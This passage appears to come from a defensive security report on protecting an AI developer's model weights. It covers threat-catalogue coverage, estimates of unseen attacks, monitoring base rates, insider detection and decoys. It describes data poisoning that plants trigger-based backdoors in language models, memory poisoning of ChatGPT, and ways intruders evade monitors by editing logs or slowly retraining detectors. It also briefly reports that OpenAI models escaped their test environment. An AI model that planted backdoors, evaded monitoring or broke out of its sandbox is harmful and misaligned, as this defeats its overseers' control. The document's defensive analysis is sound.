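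Detection also depends on what the rule matches. A rule that matches a particular filename fails once the attacker renames the file. A rule based on something the attacker cannot avoid is harder to evade, but may also flag a lot of normal work.

Security products fall well short of full coverage even by the looser measure. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022. Each product covered between 48 and 55 per cent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the rules marked low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25 per cent.

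All three products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques, often for good reason. Some of these techniques take place where the products cannot monitor, such as on social media. Others look so much like normal activity that a rule would mostly produce false alarms, so a vendor would have to add bad rules to get a perfect score. Virkud and colleagues also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as particular malware, and found that vendors sometimes gave different technique labels to rules that detected the same behaviour. Two products can therefore have different heatmaps but provide the same protection.

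BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports a study of SIEMs, the central systems in which companies collect and search their security logs. On average, 13 per cent of the detection rules could never trigger because of faults such as missing log fields. The companies already collected enough data to detect more than 90 per cent of ATT&CK techniques. The study comes from CardinalOps, a vendor that benefits from the finding, but broken rules are easy to verify.

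Suppose a developer has a green square for every technique, but its rules detect only two of eight equally common implementations, and 13 per cent of the rules are broken. The chance of detecting one step of an attack is then:

0.25 × 0.87 ≈ 22%

Most attacks take several steps and the defender needs to notice only one, so this is less alarming than it looks. With five independent steps, the chance of detecting at least one is about 71 per cent. An insider who already has access may need only two steps, which lowers the chance to 39 per cent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarise a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government. The study shows how high coverage of attack techniques can hide gaps in detecting the group's actual behaviour.

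### What the version histories show

All of this concerns attacks that are in the catalogue. Older versions of ATLAS give some idea of how much the catalogue was missing. The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), the November 2025 figures from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the version 5.5.0 totals from ThreatConnect, which sells threat-intelligence software.

| ATLAS release | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
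|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 30 | 17 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 66 | 46 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 84 | 56 |
| 5.5.0, 2026 | 97 | 58 |

The September 2025 release of ATLAS added 15 entries, most of them about agents, and later releases added a net 43 more by version 5.5.0. A developer's perfect ATLAS score from August 2025 therefore left out more than a third of that version's 155 entries.

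ATT&CK is older and grows much more slowly. Its main catalogue, which covers company networks, had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April 2026, according to that month's *Updates* from MITRE (2026). The October release had 227 and 479, about 1 per cent more.

These counts reflect cataloguing work as well as new attacks. MITRE may split one entry into two or bring back an old one. According to the October release notes for ATT&CK, MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that it had retired several versions earlier. Growth in ATLAS also reflects the companies and staff that MITRE has recruited to work on it. Still, slow growth in ATT&CK and fast growth in ATLAS are what we would expect if defenders understand ordinary intrusions fairly well and attacks on AI agents poorly.

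One of the September 2025 entries is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and obeys in later sessions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated this against ChatGPT in September 2024, making the app send a user's later conversations to a server he controlled. ATLAS had no entry for the attack during the year in between, though defenders who followed Rehberger's work could already prepare for it.

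MITRE has tried to shorten such delays with rapid investigations. In February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and matched them to ATLAS. The title of its announcement lists "new" techniques among the findings, so the incidents came before the matching ATLAS entries. Commercial tools can add further delay. ThreatConnect's product skipped from ATLAS version 4.9.1 to 5.5.0, so until that update its built-in catalogue lacked all the agent techniques from September 2025.

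### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much a record of past events leaves out. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If N is the number of recorded events and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the chance that the next event is of an unseen type is about:

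P(new) ≈ n₁ / N

If an industry group has recorded 200 incidents, and 24 types of attack appear only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 24/200, or 12 per cent. The reasoning is that an incident picked at random from the 200 would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if its type appeared once, which is true of 24 incidents.

The algebra is short. If attacks of type i make up a share pᵢ of all incidents, the probability that the next incident is of a type absent from the first N is:

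P(new) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The expected value of n₁/N is the same sum with N − 1 in place of N, which makes almost no difference when N is 200. The method does not require a list of the unseen types or a guess at how many there are. If ten more types had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95 per cent range of roughly 6 to 18 per cent.

If 12 per cent of incidents involve an unlisted type of attack, the chance of at least one among the next ten incidents is about 72 per cent, so a developer should expect to meet unlisted attacks fairly regularly. Unlisted attacks also make up a larger share of successful attacks than of attempted ones. Of 100 attempts, 12 would be unlisted and 88 listed. If the developer's controls stop 95 per cent of the listed attacks and none of the others, about 16 attacks succeed, and 12 of those are unlisted.

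The formula assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed mix of attacks. This is reasonable for words in a text or butterflies in a net, but attackers adapt to defences. They can read ATLAS as easily as defenders can, and when a control makes one technique no longer worthwhile, they move to another. The 200 recorded incidents reflect what attackers found worthwhile at the time, which changes as defenders act on the record. The 12 per cent is therefore probably too low for a developer that capable attackers are targeting.

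Missing reports can distort the estimate in either direction. Victims may fail to recognise a new kind of attack, or keep quiet about an embarrassing one. If the record left out 100 incidents, 40 of them of types that appear nowhere else, including them would raise the estimate to 64/300, or 21 per cent. But companies also have little reason to report ordinary phishing emails. If the record left out 200 incidents of familiar types instead, including them would lower the estimate to 6 per cent.

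The result also depends on how finely the group defines a type. If it treats every prompt injection as one type, it will find few types with only one case. It will find more if it separates injections by email, web page and shared file. Applying the formula to the case studies in ATLAS would not make sense, because people submit cases that others can learn from, so the collection probably contains far more unusual attacks than a random sample would.

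For these reasons, the estimate is more useful as a check on overconfidence than as a measurement. A manager who reads "100 per cent coverage" on a slide should ask how many of last year's incidents were the only ones of their type. That count does not show how much harm an unseen type of attack would do, which may range from none to the theft of the model's weights.

### A poisoned model with a valid signature

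Data poisoning is in the catalogues, but it shows how an attack can pass every check in the weights example without forgery or theft. Suppose the attacker wants the developer's next model to have a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain string of characters, called the trigger. The attacker publishes a few hundred web pages that contain the trigger followed by the unwanted behaviour. The developer's crawler collects them with the rest of its training data, and the model learns the association.

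The developer tests the finished model. It behaves normally, because none of the test prompts contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is a random string of ten letters and digits, since there are about 3.7 million billion possibilities. The developer then signs the file with its model-signing key. When a server loads the model, it checks that:

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = true

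The signature check correctly succeeds because someone used the developer's private key to sign exactly these bytes. The engineer who asks to load the model is entitled to do so, the enclave's attestation of its software is accurate, and the HSM releases the key to the right machine. None of these controls detects the model's backdoor, which activates when someone sends a prompt containing the trigger.

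Supply-chain provenance adds to a signature a signed record of the data, code and machines that produced a model. This record would also be accurate, and it would list the poisoned pages among the sources. It proves who made the file and from what, but not how the model behaves. Both are still worth having, because a signature stops an attacker from swapping the file after training, and if someone later discovers the poisoned pages, the developer can use a good provenance record to find which models were trained on them.

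Earlier work on data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data, which for a large model would mean a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more data, as they would in practice.

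The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

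For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Spot checks are unlikely to find the 250. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the training data contains around 155 million documents, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

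The result has important limits. An attack that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance but steals nothing, and an automatic filter could look for documents that end in hundreds of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They obtained similar results when they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. They also trained models to obey harmful requests during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse such requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

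Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive a realistic version of the later stages. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. Two earlier studies that they discuss found that backdoors can persist, but one used models that had seen too little data for their size, and the other did not plant its backdoors during the first stage. Souly and colleagues also did not test models as large as the one in the example. At two bytes per parameter, its terabyte of weights would hold 500 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model in their study. The number of poisoned documents needed might stay constant at that scale, but 250 is not a known figure for frontier models.

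Even so, the study is a good reason to stop treating the size of a training set as protection. It also suggests that defenders have an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then search both the data and the finished model for as long as it likes. A string that appears in 250 unrelated documents and nowhere else on the web is suspicious, and a program can search for that pattern without knowing the trigger.

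### Software flaws that AI systems find

A threat catalogue lists kinds of attack, not individual software flaws. ATT&CK has an entry for breaking into an internet-facing program, and a developer can mark that entry as covered while running a program with a flaw that nobody has reported. Separate databases record individual flaws, but only after someone finds and discloses them. Several recent attacks on AMD's enclaves are similar in kind, since they interfere with the same internal network, but each exploits a different flaw.

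AI systems have begun to find such flaws themselves. OpenAI has admitted that its models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which nobody had given them as an exercise. The admission is credible because OpenAI had every reason to keep the models inside, but a single escape does not show how often models find new flaws or how much computing power they need to do so. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. These additions are evidence that attackers use AI, though "AI-assisted" covers much more than finding new flaws.

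Defenders can use the same models to search their own code before attackers do, and they have the advantage of the source code and permission to test. But they still have to fix the flaws they find. Fabricked became public eight months after AMD learned of it. Suppose a software vendor can repair 20 flaws a month and AI tools start to report 50. After six months, 180 known flaws would remain unrepaired, and an attacker with a similar model may find any of them independently.

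Easier discovery also makes the 12 per cent estimate less reliable. Types of attack that were rare because they took an expert months of work may become common within a year, and no one could predict that change from the record of past incidents.

### Limiting the damage from an unknown attack

The best argument for zero trust against unlisted attacks is that segmentation, which divides a system into parts with a gate between them, and least privilege do not depend on recognising an attack. A thief who compromises an account that can reach only one model gets only that model, whether they used a stolen password or a technique that ATLAS does not yet list. This is what "assume breach" means in practice.

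The argument works when the attacker lands in one part of the system and has to cross a working gate to reach the rest. Suppose a developer divides its systems into ten equally valuable segments. An unknown attack on one segment then costs a tenth of the total. But the segments share some components, such as the policy administrator, and a flaw in one of these may open all ten. If 5 per cent of unknown attacks hit a shared component, the average loss is:

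0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.5% of the total

Segmentation has cut the loss by more than 85 per cent. Dividing the system into 100 segments would lower the average loss further, to about 6 per cent, but more than four-fifths of the remaining loss would come from the shared components. Beyond that point, the developer could gain much more by simplifying those components and reducing their number than by adding segments. The package service through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages was one such shared component.

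Least privilege helps much less when the first system an attacker breaks into already holds what they want. An intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in the software that runs the model can read the decrypted weights in that machine's memory without passing another access check. Limits on outgoing data may still slow the theft.

A poisoned model can do damage through its ordinary answers. Segmentation does not stop a customer chatbot from giving a bad answer to someone who sends the trigger. If the same model drives the deployment agent, least privilege matters a great deal, because it determines which files the agent can copy or delete once triggered. Whoever sets an agent's permissions should therefore assume that its model may have a backdoor, even when the model has a valid signature and has passed every test.

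A new attack also rarely uses only new steps. In the OpenClaw investigation, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because a defender who blocks one can stop many attacks. The release of the decryption key is such a point for the stored weights, so a strict rule about where the HSM may send the key works even against techniques nobody has named, unless they exploit an unknown flaw in the HSM itself.

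## Continuous monitoring: what it detects and what it misses

A strict rule about key release stops only the people and agents who fail to meet its conditions. An engineer who plans to sell the model can meet them, and so can an agent following a planted instruction. Once they have the key, the developer can stop them only by noticing what they do and cutting off their access. Zero trust therefore includes continuous monitoring, in which the developer keeps collecting and analyzing data on activity and device state so that it can withdraw access it has already granted.

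### From a log entry to a closed session

When the engineer loads the model, the laptop reports its software version and patches, the policy engine logs its approval, the HSM logs the key release, and network equipment counts the data leaving the server. A central system collects these records, called telemetry, and compares them with rules and with a baseline of normal activity.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), distinguishes two kinds of intrusion detection. Signature detection looks for behaviour someone has already identified as bad, so it misses attacks nobody has described. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular person or machine. It can catch new attacks and abuse of legitimate access, but it also flags innocent people who do something for the first time.

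If the comparison finds suspicious activity, the software raises an alert. The policy administrator can then pause the session until the engineer logs in again, or end it. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles alerts, investigates and decides whether to restore access. What the analyst learns should go back into the rules and the baseline for future monitoring.

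The monitoring loop can use only the data the developer collects. In one design that Rose and colleagues describe, staff connect through a web portal with no monitoring software on their devices, so the organisation may know nothing about a device between visits to the portal. Monitoring of AI agents is a newer gap. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US defence agency's finding that 44 per cent of surveyed organisations had little or no visibility into what their agents did. The article's author works for a security vendor, but the figure comes from the agency.

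### Judging a request by what came before

A policy engine can judge each request alone or consider the requester's recent behaviour as well. Rose and colleagues call the first kind of trust algorithm singular and the second contextual. A singular algorithm is faster, but it can miss an attack that uses only the account's permitted actions. In their example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the account suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, but a singular one would not, because each request is permitted.

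Scoring is a good way to take context into account. Suppose the engine gives up to 40 points for proof of identity, 30 for the state of the device and 30 for behaviour, and requires 85 to load the weights. The engineer, on a patched laptop at a normal hour, scores 98. If someone uses the same credentials and laptop in an unfamiliar country at three in the morning, the behaviour score drops to 5 and the total to 75, so the engine requires more proof or denies access.

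Unlike fixed criteria, a score lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. If a less sensitive file needed only 65 points, a laptop that scored zero for its condition could still get access with a perfect identity check and normal behaviour. For the weights file, the developer should set fixed requirements for identity and device, and use the score only to make access harder.

Using context also adds overhead, because the engine has to store a history for every account and the gates have to keep reporting what each account does. Rose and colleagues warn that repeated login prompts for normal behaviour make a system hard to use.

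Counting daily requests helps only when a theft takes many in one day. A thief who used the human resources account to open 60 extra records a day would keep the daily total under 100 and have 1,200 records after 20 working days. The weights thief needs to load the model only once, and the engineer may do that every week. To catch that theft, the monitoring system would need information on whether the engineer had a reason to load the model that day.

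### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Attacks are rare, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable in practice. Consider a company with a million sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. The probability that an alert is real is:

P(malicious | alert) = (10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

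The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for ten true ones. At ten minutes per alert, the company would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days to read them all. Catching every attack instead of 99 per cent would barely change the result. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent.

Judging a detector by its 99 per cent accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson considered a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions that left ten records each. With a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, a detector that caught every intrusion record would be right about two-thirds of its alarms. If it caught only 70 per cent of those records, it would still be right about 58 per cent of its alarms.

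Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. It is therefore uncertain what share of false alarms a trained analyst would tolerate.

A developer can reduce the number of false alarms by limiting close monitoring to fewer sessions. If only 200 sessions a day touch the weights, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent gives one false alarm every five days. With one malicious session a year, only about 1 per cent of the alerts would be real, but the team would have days to investigate each one. Axelsson doubted that spare time would help, because an officer who keeps finding nothing learns to ignore the alarm. That concern applies more to a lone officer with other duties than to a team guarding the company's most valuable file. The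 developer can also plant test attacks so that analysts regularly find something. Airport X-ray software does this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

### Tests of insider detection

Researchers have not tested most published insider-threat detectors at a realistic base rate. They usually use the CERT dataset, the simulated logs of an invented company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one version has 1,000 employees and nearly 33 million activities, into which experts inserted 7,316 malicious ones by 70 employees. At that proportion, an employer of 100,000 people would have 7,000 hostile insiders. If the detector in the example above judged these activities one by one, about 18 per cent of its alerts would be real, compared with 1 per cent there.

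The simulated behaviour is also too simple. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that CERT has no social engineering, no multi-stage gathering of data and none of the chat threads or code reviews found in a modern company's systems. Other datasets have their own flaws. TWOS recorded real people, but *Chimera* (2025) points out that they were taking part in a competition and active around the clock.

These flaws make good results hard to interpret. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false positives on the 1,000-employee version of CERT from about 80 a day to about six. That is a large improvement, but the same rate at a company of 100,000 would mean more than 600 a day, and the paper mistakenly describes CERT as data from a real enterprise. A later version of CERT has only five insiders, which *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026)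 acknowledges is too few to support broad claims. It also found that the reasons a model gives for flagging someone depend on whom it compares them with, so an analyst who reads "unusually late logins" should check whose logins were used for comparison.

The most realistic test comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that Google has used since 2018. For each access, one neural network turns facts about the employee into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the document, database table or internal website. The further apart the two lists are, the more suspicious the access. The detector represents each document by the people who have opened it before, not by its contents, so it can score access to a new document as soon as some people have opened it.

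Google had too few real thefts to train on, so the team made artificial ones. They paired one employee's details with a document that a different employee had opened, and trained the model to tell these mismatches from real accesses. In theory, this teaches the model to rank each action a and employee context c by a quantity called lift:

lift(a, c) = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))

A low lift means employees like this one open similar resources less often than would be expected by chance. If the weights team accounts for 1 per cent of all accesses and 80 per cent of those to the weights file, its lift for that file is 80. If the sales staff account for 10 per cent of all accesses and 0.1 per cent of those to the file, their lift is 0.01. The weights team will look normal even if hardly anyone opens the file.

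For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks using their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including model weights. Facade detected the attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent per person per day, or fewer than ten false alarms a day among 100,000 employees. For single suspicious accesses, the rate was as low as 0.0003 per cent, which would mean three false alarms a day in the million-session example. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict threshold also misses more attacks.

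These figures are much better than those from the CERT studies, and they come from real company activity. But Google tested its own system, used only 15 volunteers, and told them to do exactly what Facade is designed to detect. An engineer who steals the model they work on has a high lift, meaning that the access looks normal for that person. Google had been using Facade for about four years when Linwei Ding began copying files he had permission to read, and he continued for about a year. Facade also does not distinguish between viewing a document and sharing it.

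To reduce false alarms, Facade discards a suspicious access if several people in similar jobs did much the same thing around the same time. Kantchelian and colleagues justify this by arguing that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That is reasonable for employees, but developers should not apply the filter to AI agents, because the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face together would have looked like colleagues working on a shared project.

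### How long intruders go unnoticed

The damage from a theft in progress grows until someone cuts off access. If the thief takes data at a steady rate r, the loss is roughly:

Loss = r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to cut access)

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, publishes the best-known figures for the first of these delays. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time an intruder spent in a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14 in the firm's 2025 investigations. For espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers, the median was 122 days. That is longer than the 93 days a thief would need to send out the terabyte of weights under a one-megabit-per-second limit.

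The median covers only intrusions that somebody found and asked Mandiant to investigate. Counting thefts that remain undetected would raise it. Ransomware gangs probably lower it, because they reveal themselves when they demand payment. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to intruders who hide in equipment such as routers, where the usual monitoring software does not run. Organisations are getting better at finding intruders themselves, and were the first to do so in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent.

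Attackers have become much faster. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another doing the damage. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours. By 2025 it was 22 seconds, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Analysts used to have a reasonable chance of preventing the serious attack even if they left a minor alert for a few hours, but they no longer do.

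Government exercises show how much monitoring depends on the people who review the alerts. CISA's testers attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods and published the results in August 2026. The first, a government body, never noticed the attack. It had thousands of false alarms, many of them ranked as more serious than the genuine alerts (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). Analysts looked at one genuine alert, could not work out who owned the server, and closed the alert as a false positive.

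The second organisation, a water utility, caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The testers had to continue as if they had already got in, and then took control of the whole network there too. The utility's staff later quarantined a machine on the route to its industrial equipment, but its alerts about the cloud accounts came after the testers had gained access.

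In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, a strategist at a security vendor compares a government body with a utility. Neither lacked alerts. The utility had tuned its alerts to its normal activity, and its analysts had the authority to act. The government body had several SOCs with different detection products, and none could see what the others saw. Tools were therefore part of the gap between the two organisations, although the strategist says they had nothing to do with it.

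In an earlier exercise, CISA (2023) tested an organisation whose security it considered mature. The organisation detected nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. An ordinary access check, a request for a second login factor, did keep them out of one sensitive system. These cases do not show how a typical company would do, because there are only a handful of them and some organisations ask to be tested, as in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*.

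### When to shut down automatically

Even in the utility's two minutes, an AI agent that takes five actions a second would take 600. Nitin Pillai of the security vendor Appgate warned in December 2026 that analysts who investigate alerts and step in by hand may be too slow to prevent a theft, MeriTalk reports. His company is developing a switch that automatically quarantines an agent when it departs from its normal behaviour. For critical systems, he would let organisations keep a person in the decision so that a false alarm does not stop essential work.

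The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that an immediate shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of shutting down an innocent session. Acting at once is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

When 1 per cent of alerts are real, a response is worthwhile only if the loss it could prevent is more than 99 times its cost. If a fresh login costs $10 of an engineer's time, the developer should demand one whenever it could prevent a loss of more than $990. If halting a large training run costs $1 million, the developer should halt it only if that could prevent a loss of more than $99 million. The developer can therefore automate cheap, reversible responses to weak alerts, but needs better evidence for expensive ones.

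Waiting for more signals can provide better evidence of an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. In the million-session example, one alert means a 1 per cent chance of an attack. A second alert from an independent detector of the same quality raises the chance to about 91 per cent. But if both detectors react to the same thing, such as a login at an odd hour, the second alert adds very little evidence.

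Waiting after the HSM has released the file's key is useless and gives a thief more time. The developer can instead delay the release. Copying the weights to a server takes more than 13 minutes anyway, so the HSM could withhold the key for the first five minutes while the monitoring system checks the request, and most engineers would not notice the delay.

Attackers can also exploit automatic shutdown. Someone who knows what triggers it can stop the developer's work whenever they like. If staff respond by raising the threshold, the next theft becomes easier.

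Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself do damage. An agent that is moving files may have deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones. The developer should design such tasks to stop safely at any point, for example by keeping the old copies until someone has checked the new ones.

### Intruders in the monitoring system

So far the telemetry has been true. An intruder who controls a server can often edit its log as well, and remove the entries that would reveal the theft. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible by linking each entry to the one before it:

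hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a one-way hash function, like the one in AMD's versioned key. If someone alters entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later value in the chain change. An intruder can recalculate all of those values, so the server has to send its latest value, perhaps once a minute, to a separate system where the intruder cannot change it.

Another method protects each entry with a secret key, then hashes that key to make the next key and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key, so they cannot forge the morning's entries. Neither method stops the intruder from writing false entries after noon, or none at all, so the separate system should also raise an alert if a server stops reporting.

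Organisations also need to keep their logs long enough. Kutscher describes malicious software that stayed on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. By the time they find an intruder like this, they have no record of how it got in.

Device health reports can be wrong even when nobody has forged them. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes memory scans that followed 82,000 security alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The security software had already marked 51 per cent of the infected machines as "mitigated", so a policy engine that relied on that label would have treated them as clean. The article doesn't give the number of healthy machines with the same label, so its figures can't show how often the label is wrong. The figures also appear to come from a vendor.

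A better check compares records from systems that different people administer. In the weights example, the policy engine counts approvals, the HSM counts key releases and the storage server counts reads of the file. If the HSM released 41 keys for 40 approvals, someone should investigate the extra release. To hide it, an intruder would have to change records in more than one system. The comparison helps much less if one administrator account controls all three systems.

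Anomaly detection can fail even when the logs are accurate. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach a self-learning detector that malicious activity is normal. For example, the human resources system might compare the number of records an account opens each day with its average over the past 30 days, and raise an alert at four times that average. A thief who starts at 25 records a day and opens 2 per cent more each day would reach almost 900 a day after 180 days, without ever exceeding about 1.3 times the average. A fixed daily cap would stop this, and a comparison with colleagues or with last year's activity would probably reveal it.

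Facade may have a mild form of the same problem, because it represents a document by its past readers, and each time a thief opens the document, the thief is counted among them. Its designers found that a small amount of malicious activity in the training data did little harm, but that doesn't show how well Facade would detect a patient attacker who knows how it works.

The people who run the monitoring can defeat it most easily. In the 2026 exercise, CISA's testers read the SOC's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them, then recorded keystrokes and screens on the analysts' own computers. A dishonest analyst can see the same information without hacking anything, and can also exempt an account, raise a threshold or close an alert. The developer should require a second person to approve these actions and send a copy of every alert to a team with a different manager. Investigators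 also need a way to communicate outside the systems they are investigating.

### Decoys

A decoy is a false file, account or key that nobody has any reason to use. The developer might store a file named like an unreleased model beside the real weights, or create a key in the HSM that no program calls. Almost any use of a decoy is suspicious, so decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem. CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency recommends them alongside zero trust, particularly near valuable resources, because intruders who use legitimate credentials and tools are otherwise hard to tell from staff.

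If an intruder finds one real weights file among four convincing decoys and opens one of the five at random, there is an 80 per cent chance of raising an alert. An engineer who knows which file is real can avoid the decoys, so they do little against the best-informed insiders. The alerts are also less reliable where AI agents work, because an agent that opens every file in a folder will trigger them without any bad intent. The developer could keep such agents out of that folder or accept some false alarms.

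Decoy data can also trace a leak after it has happened. If each person's copy of a confidential document has a slightly different harmless detail, a leaked copy shows whose it was, though not whether that person leaked it.

### Which signal fits which gap

The signals in the table come from different places, and a developer that relies only on login records would miss nearly all of them.

| Gap | Useful signal | Blind spot | Response |
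|---|---|---|---|
| Policy error | An account reads data that its team has never needed, or a tag changes just before a read | If the error is old, the baseline already includes the extra access | Withdraw the access, correct the rule and search old logs for earlier use |
| Forged attestation | One chip's key signs reports from two places, or a report names a server that is missing from the inventory | A forged report from an expected server looks genuine | Stop sending keys to the affected chip or firmware version, and encrypt the weights again |
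| Key misuse | The HSM's count of releases or signatures does not match the approvals | A thief can use a copied key offline without leaving a record | Revoke the key, replace it and assume that the thief has read whatever it protected |
| Human insider | An employee opens material far from their own work, or much more than usual | A thief takes only what their job involves | Pause the session, ask someone who knows the work and preserve the evidence |
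| AI agent | An agent goes beyond its task, or many agents write to the same unexpected place | A permitted action does harm, or the harm is complete before an alert | Suspend the agent automatically, along with others that share its credentials or task |
| Uncatalogued attack | Someone uses a decoy, independent records disagree, or a server sends out more data than its work explains | No sensor covers the component under attack, or a poisoned model behaves normally until its trigger appears | Isolate that part of the system and copy the machine's memory before restarting it |

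Comparing the HSM's count with the approvals is probably the best place to start. It takes little computing power, produces few false alarms and covers a step that anyone stealing the stored weights must go through, unless they have the master key. Monitoring for human insiders requires far more data about far more people.

### The cost to staff

Facade uses an employee's meetings, code reviews, managers, cost centre, job type and length of employment to estimate what is normal for them. Google limits the intrusion by leaving out private meetings and the contents of files, but the system still keeps a daily record of who works with whom. A manager could misuse this record, and a spy would find it useful.

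At ten false alarms a day among 100,000 employees, an innocent employee has about a 17 per cent chance of being flagged at least once over five years, if the alarms fall at random. In practice they will fall more often on people whose work crosses team boundaries, such as auditors and safety researchers. An employee who reads another team's test results before reporting a safety concern would look much like the volunteers in Google's test. If alerts went straight to that employee's manager, the monitoring system would expose the people a developer's whistleblowing policy is meant to protect. A separate team should review each alert first, without seeing the employee's name until the evidence justifies it.

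Privacy and security also conflict over how long to keep records. Staff have good reason to want detailed logs of their activity deleted quickly, but an intruder who stays for 400 days can be traced only with logs that go back further. The developer can keep some records longer than others. At 200 key releases a day and one kilobyte for each, a year of HSM records takes up 73 megabytes and reveals little about anyone's private life, so there is no reason to delete it. Records of meetings and document reading reveal much more, but Google trained Facade on a year of activity, and a developer that kept less would probably get a less accurate detector.
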